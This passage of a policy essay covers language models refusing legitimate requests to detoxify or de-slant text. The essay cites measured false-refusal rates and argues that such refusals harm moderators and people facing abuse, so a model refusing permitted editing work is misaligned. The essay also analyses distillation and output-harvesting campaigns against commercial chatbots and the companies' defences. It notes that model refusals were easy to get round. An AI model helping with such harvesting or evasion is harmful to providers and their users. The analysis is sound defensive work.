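A value editor that works on whole answers would need longer texts, but 10,000 articles of 600 words each total only 6 million words, a modest amount for a business that uses a chatbot every day. A usage cap low enough to prevent someone from collecting this much text would also block many ordinary customers.

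### The 2026 disclosures

Companies do catch people who collect answers on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes an attempt to copy the reasoning of Google's Gemini models.

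Anthropic then accused the technology company Alibaba of a larger campaign, as Ofonagoro reported in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026). By September it was attributing far more traffic to Alibaba, according to the American radio station WDEZ. These are the figures that the two companies gave:

| Disclosure | Alleged operator | Accounts | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
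| Google, February | Not named | Not given | Over 100,000 prompts |
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 exchanges |
| Anthropic, February | Moonshot | Hundreds | Over 3.4 million exchanges |
| Anthropic, February | MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million exchanges |
| Anthropic, June | Alibaba | Almost 25,000 | 28.8 million exchanges |
| Anthropic, September | Alibaba | More than 3,500 at the peak | More than 151 million exchanges, May to July |

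The two Alibaba figures may overlap. At its peak, the campaign collected nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 per account. At that rate it could have matched the size of ParaDetox in about ten minutes, so the detection of such a large campaign is weak evidence that a company would notice someone collecting a ParaDetox-sized set of corrections.

The content of a single request rarely revealed a campaign. In Anthropic's example, an instruction to act as an expert data analyst looked harmless until variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The company traced campaigns to their operators through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times.

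Of these campaigns, DeepSeek's came closest to collecting corrections. Among other things, its operators had Claude write "censorship-safe alternatives" to politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

DeepSeek has apparently collected rewrites from an aligned model, Claude, for a political purpose. But Claude rewrote questions, not slanted texts, and DeepSeek seems to have wanted to use the rewrites as they were, without reversing them. The campaign was the smallest in Anthropic's February disclosure, so its detection is mildly encouraging. However, its 150,000 exchanges are still more than seven times the size of ParaDetox, and the operators left many clues.

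OpenAI reported similar activity in February, when it told a US House committee that DeepSeek was using "new, obfuscated methods" to get past OpenAI's defences, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Just Security, an online law and policy journal, quotes OpenAI as saying that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect outputs automatically and hid their access behind other companies' services.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September, describes an operation that began by early July and manipulated OpenAI's models into reproducing their protected reasoning. OpenAI linked part of the operation to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) that OpenAI gave no hard evidence for the link.

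The evidence for these campaigns comes mostly from companies with a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying their models. A joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) broadly supports the companies' account and names the same developers and several others, but the agencies may have relied partly on the companies' own information.

The alleged operators are AI developers, and most of them sought skills such as programming and reasoning. The propagandists that Google tracks used Gemini for more ordinary work, such as drafting articles and translating. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw no direct attacks by these propagandists on Google's models in 2025, and it attributes the attempts at copying to private companies and researchers. The group could have missed propagandists quietly collecting corrections, but there is no sign that they were collecting answers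 on a large scale.

### What the new defences protect

The companies responded by banning accounts, sharing information with one another and checking identities more often. Anthropic may require customers to verify their identity if it sees signs that they are reselling access or working from an unsupported country such as China, Russia or Iran, and it bans accounts that fail, according to its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) that OpenAI bans thousands of accounts in a typical week and sometimes tens of thousands.

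Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new methods have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99%. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026) that, in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract a model's reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, but only 0.2% of the time against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

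Both results concern reasoning, the private working that a model writes before it answers. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic measured its improvement in "reasoning tokens". Competitors want the reasoning because it shows how a model solves hard problems. A developer can hide it and still give customers the answer they asked for.

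A value editor would learn from the chatbot's answers, so hiding the model's reasoning would not prevent an adversary from training one. When a newspaper editor asks a chatbot to remove the slant from an article, the chatbot has to show the corrected article, and an adversary who makes the same request receives the same thing. Bans and identity checks would still help, but only after the company had noticed that something was wrong.

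Outside judgements of the defences are cautious. The CNAS (2026) report, from a Washington think tank, called them insufficient in June, before the latest improvements. Toner (2026) warned the US Senate's judiciary committee that some measures against distillation could backfire, for instance by making American companies less competitive. Toner recommends measures that also protect against other threats, such as sharing intelligence and helping companies monitor misuse. These would suit the problem of value editors too, since an expensive defence is hard to justify against something nobody is known to have built.

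### Corrections and ordinary moderation

Anthropic lists three hallmarks of a distillation attack: a huge volume of requests in a few narrow areas, very repetitive structure, and content that would be valuable for training a model. But a moderation team's requests can have all three. The team sends the same instruction thousands of times, each time with a different abusive comment, and the answers would be good training data for a detoxifier.

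Moderators also deal with new comments as they arrive, whereas an adversary might work through an archive. Moderators on a large forum see abuse from all sides, while someone building a value editor might mostly submit texts that lean the same way. A detector could look for a long series of requests to remove the same slant.

But plenty of honest work is one-sided too. A charity that supports refugees might mostly correct texts hostile to refugees, and a team that monitors Russian state media would send a chatbot the same articles as a Russian propagandist. Academic researchers are an even harder case. ParaDeHate harvested corrections from a commercial chatbot, as an adversary would, but for a good purpose. None of the companies' disclosures describes a test of whether a detector can tell such users from an adversary.

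Detecting harvested corrections would require an extremely low false alarm rate, because nearly everyone who asks for corrections is presumably honest. Anthropic says its defences against reasoning extraction have a false alarm rate below 0.1% (杨, *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%*, DoNews, 2026). Suppose 100,000 customers used a chatbot to correct text, ten of them dishonestly. A detector with a 0.1% false alarm rate would wrongly flag about 100 honest customers and catch at most ten dishonest ones.

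Even that rate would probably be hard to reach, because a request to make a text fairer is not suspicious in itself, unlike an attempt to manipulate a model into revealing its protected reasoning, which honest customers have little reason to make.

### The website is easier to notice

Access limits should work better against West and Aydin's wrapper website than against the adversary's earlier step of collecting the corrections. The adversary collects them only once, but the website has to relay every question a citizen asks. If 100,000 people each asked five questions a day, the site would send 500,000 requests daily, more than 20 times the number of rewrites in ParaDetox.

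Companies already look for this kind of traffic because there is a large market for reselling access to blocked chatbots. Anthropic found one reseller running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing its customers' ordinary questions with requests made for distillation. The reseller replaced banned accounts with new ones. The NSA, CISA and the FBI advise companies to watch for accounts that use far more than their subscription would suggest, or that reach their maximum usage as soon as they are opened.

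A reseller that Anthropic links to MiniMax has a structure similar to the wrapper website's. It offers access to American models, and Anthropic thinks MiniMax set it up to collect customers' conversations and train its own models on them. Nothing suggests that the reseller alters the answers, but a Chinese developer was probably already relaying messages between users and a foreign chatbot, as a value editor would have to do.

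Anthropic now tries to trace resellers' accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning each account separately. This could eventually cut off a wrapper website, though it might miss a small one or one whose operator uses many resellers. If the site were cut off, the adversary would still have the value editor on their own computer and could use it to edit a different chatbot's answers, but could no longer draw on the blocked chatbot's knowledge. The companies' figures cover only what they detected, so outsiders don't know how much similar traffic remains.

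### Making answers less useful for training

If a company can't stop suspicious customers from collecting answers, it could give them answers that make poor training data. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering responses to customers suspected of distillation, which means training a "student" model on another model's outputs. Google Threat Intelligence Group says Google already has defences that "can degrade student model performance", but the group doesn't explain how they work or report how they affect ordinary users.

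OpenAI has tested a simpler defence, which replaces the full reasoning with a summary. It trained copies of the same student model on either a stronger model's full reasoning or the summaries and final answers that customers see. The students trained on the full reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests, 凤凰网 reports. Most users lose little because they want the answer more than the working, but a summary makes it harder for some to check where a mistake came from.

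A correction has no such spare material to remove, so the company would have to damage the corrected text. That text is only the editor's input, and the translation experiments suggest that random damage to the input would achieve very little.

A consistent change would do more harm, because the editor would learn to reverse it along with the slant, and its answers might then sound strange. However, the adversary has the original of every text and could compare it with the corrected version. NSA, CISA and FBI report that the Chinese developers already check the quality of harvested answers to detect such countermeasures.

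These changes would harm honest users whenever the company suspected the wrong person. A customer who is refused at least knows to look for help elsewhere. Someone who received a subtly altered correction might publish it, and in a news report, a small change of wording can easily introduce a factual error. Anthropic says it wants countermeasures that don't make the product worse for legitimate customers, which seems achievable for hidden reasoning but much less so for corrected text.

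### How often chatbots already refuse

The remaining option is for the chatbot to refuse to correct the text. Developers don't seem to have adopted this as a policy against value editors, but their models sometimes refuse because the text they are supposed to clean up looks harmful. These are called false refusals because the requests are legitimate.

Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, measured how often models refuse to rewrite toxic text. They gave nine models roughly 47,000 toxic English posts from three collections, with one short instruction to remove the toxicity and keep the meaning. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini and seven open models from Meta, Google, Alibaba and Mistral.

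Refusal rates ranged from about 3% to 32%, depending on the model and the collection. On ParaDetox they ranged from 3.7% to 20.1%. They were generally highest on HateXplain, where many posts name a particular group. Mistral's Mixtral had the lowest rate of the nine models on ParaDetox and the highest on HateXplain, so a model that rarely refuses one kind of abusive text can refuse another kind often.

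These rates include answers in which the model rewrote the post but added moral advice. Counting these answers makes sense for measuring how much a chatbot annoys its users, but it overstates how much an adversary loses, because the adversary can easily cut the advice and keep the corrected text.

Another language model, Microsoft's Phi-4, classified each answer as a refusal or not. On a sample of 200 answers, two people's labels matched 94.5% of the time, while Phi-4's matched one of those people's labels 83.5% of the time. The refusal rates are therefore approximate, particularly the lowest ones.

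The models didn't refuse all subjects equally. To measure this, Im and colleagues calculated a ratio for each subject:

R = share of refused posts about the subject / share of all posts about the subject

The ratio is a subject's share of the refusals divided by its share of the posts. If posts about religion made up 20% of the collection and 30% of the refusals, the ratio would be 1.5. A ratio of 1 means that the models refused a subject in proportion to its share of the posts. Averaged over the models and collections, the ratio was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion, 1.36 for political ideology and 0.81 for gender and sex, the lowest.

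Refusing more often on those three subjects gives little protection, even though a propagandist would probably care about them most, because the ratio compares each subject with a low average. With a ratio of 1.63, a model that refuses 12% of all posts would refuse about 20% of those about nationality and correct the other 80%. It would refuse about 16% of those about political ideology, so an adversary would need about 120 seed texts to get 100 corrections.

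The refusals might have more effect on which texts the adversary can use. The refused posts were generally more toxic than the average post in their collection. Hostile meaning mattered more than swear words, which appeared in only about 20% of the refused HateXplain posts. If a model refuses the most hateful seed texts, an editor trained on the rest will be less likely to write like them. This would matter much more to someone who wants to generate hate speech than to a state broadcaster whose propaganda is calm and grammatical.

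Refusal also varied by language. Google's Gemma 2 refused more than 40% of the Spanish posts, but most models refused less often in the other languages than in English. Political ideology was among the most over-represented subjects in several languages. Each language's posts came from a different collection, so the posts themselves may explain some of the differences.

The refusals also proved easy to avoid: one simple workaround reduced GPT-4o-mini's rate on HateXplain from about 12% to 1%.

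The study tested models on hate speech and other abuse, so it can't show how often they refuse to correct slanted journalism. In West and Aydin's example, ChatGPT readily corrected the slanted sentence about Ukraine. The study's models are also much older or smaller than today's best commercial ones, which could refuse more often or less often.

### What refusing would cost

Corrections are useful to many people. Instead of deleting an abusive comment, a moderator can offer its writer a civil version, and a newspaper editor can check a contributor's article for loaded wording. Someone who receives an abusive email from a customer or a former partner may need to know what the sender is asking for without reading the insults. Someone who has drafted an angry letter may want a better version to send.

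False refusals already cause some of this harm. At the rates that Im and colleagues found, a team that needed 10,000 posts rewritten would have between 300 and 3,200 refused or returned with a lecture. These would include a disproportionate number of the worst posts and of those that attack people for their nationality or religion, so the people who most need help with abuse would tend to get less of it than others.

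The problem also occurs outside detoxification. Im and colleagues cite earlier tests in which models often refused plainly safe requests because the wording was ambiguous. They also cite evidence that detoxifiers work worse on African American English and other minority dialects. A policy of refusing to correct hostile or slanted text would probably increase such errors, since the model would have to decide which texts were too slanted to correct.

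### What refusing would achieve

If one company refused to correct text, it would remove very little of the supply of corrections to train on. ParaDetox and the Wikipedia collection are public, and people made both without a chatbot. The rewrites in ParaDetox cost less than $1,000 in total. An adversary could pay for a similar collection on a subject of its choice, although whole articles would cost much more than short sentences.

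Open models can do the work even more cheaply. *SynthDetoxM* took about 31,000 toxic texts from public collections and used nine open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters to rewrite them. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, a mid-sized model from 2024, produced more of the accepted rewrites than any other model. Its main fault was that it occasionally inserted Chinese words.

No company can withdraw models that people have already downloaded. Even an agreement among all commercial developers would leave them available. A company that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may be withholding knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere, whereas one that refuses to correct text is withholding an ordinary editing skill, such as removing an insult or a loaded adjective.

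Commercial models might still make better pairs for long political articles, where the slant can lie in what the writer left out. Existing collections offer little help because they consist mostly of short texts, and a weaker model could miss half of what needs changing. If a value editor needed very good corrections of whole articles, refusal would have some effect until open models caught up. The translation experiments suggest that the editor wouldn't need such good corrections, because fairly rough inputs were good enough there.

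It would be odd for a chatbot to refuse both to slant a text and to remove a slant, because that treats the two requests as equally harmful. Users would be left with the text they started with, which would help propagandists on a platform full of propaganda.

### Alternatives to a minimal edit

A chatbot could make collecting pairs less convenient by explaining what is wrong with a text, such as which words are loaded, and leaving the user to fix it. A student would probably learn more from this than from a finished correction, but a moderator with 500 comments to review couldn't use it.

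Explanations might not slow an adversary down much either. An open model could make the edit by following the explanation's expert guidance. The explanation would also label each piece of slant, which a bare correction doesn't do, so this alternative could improve the adversary's training data. It would be worth testing before any developer adopted it.

Summarising is more promising for some purposes. The person with the abusive email could get a sentence saying the writer wants a refund by Friday, which is probably more useful than a polite version of the whole message. But a summary matches its original much less closely than a minimal edit does. An editor trained to turn summaries back into originals would learn to expand a short text into a long slanted one, inventing most of the details, so it would be poor at changing an answer's values while keeping its facts.

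But a summary can't replace a correction for somebody who wants to publish the text. The adversary could also give up on editing and instead train a model to write propaganda from short notes. The result would lack the accuracy and polish of the commercial chatbot's answer, but it might be good enough for a fake news site.

A provider could also keep making minimal edits for everyone but require an identity check from customers who want them in bulk. Someone editing one angry letter would notice no difference, and a moderation company would go through the check once. But special access attracts fraud. Anthropic found that distillers most often set up fraudulent accounts through its programmes for education, security research and start-ups, and it has since tightened verification for them.

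None of these alternatives has been tested as a defence against a value editor. A useful experiment would give the same slanted articles to a chatbot under each policy, train an editor on its responses, and have honest users rate how useful they found the help. Of these measures, the check on bulk customers probably has the best balance of benefits and drawbacks. It preserves the service and would make a wrapper website harder to run, although an adversary willing to settle for an open model's corrections could still build the editor without an account.
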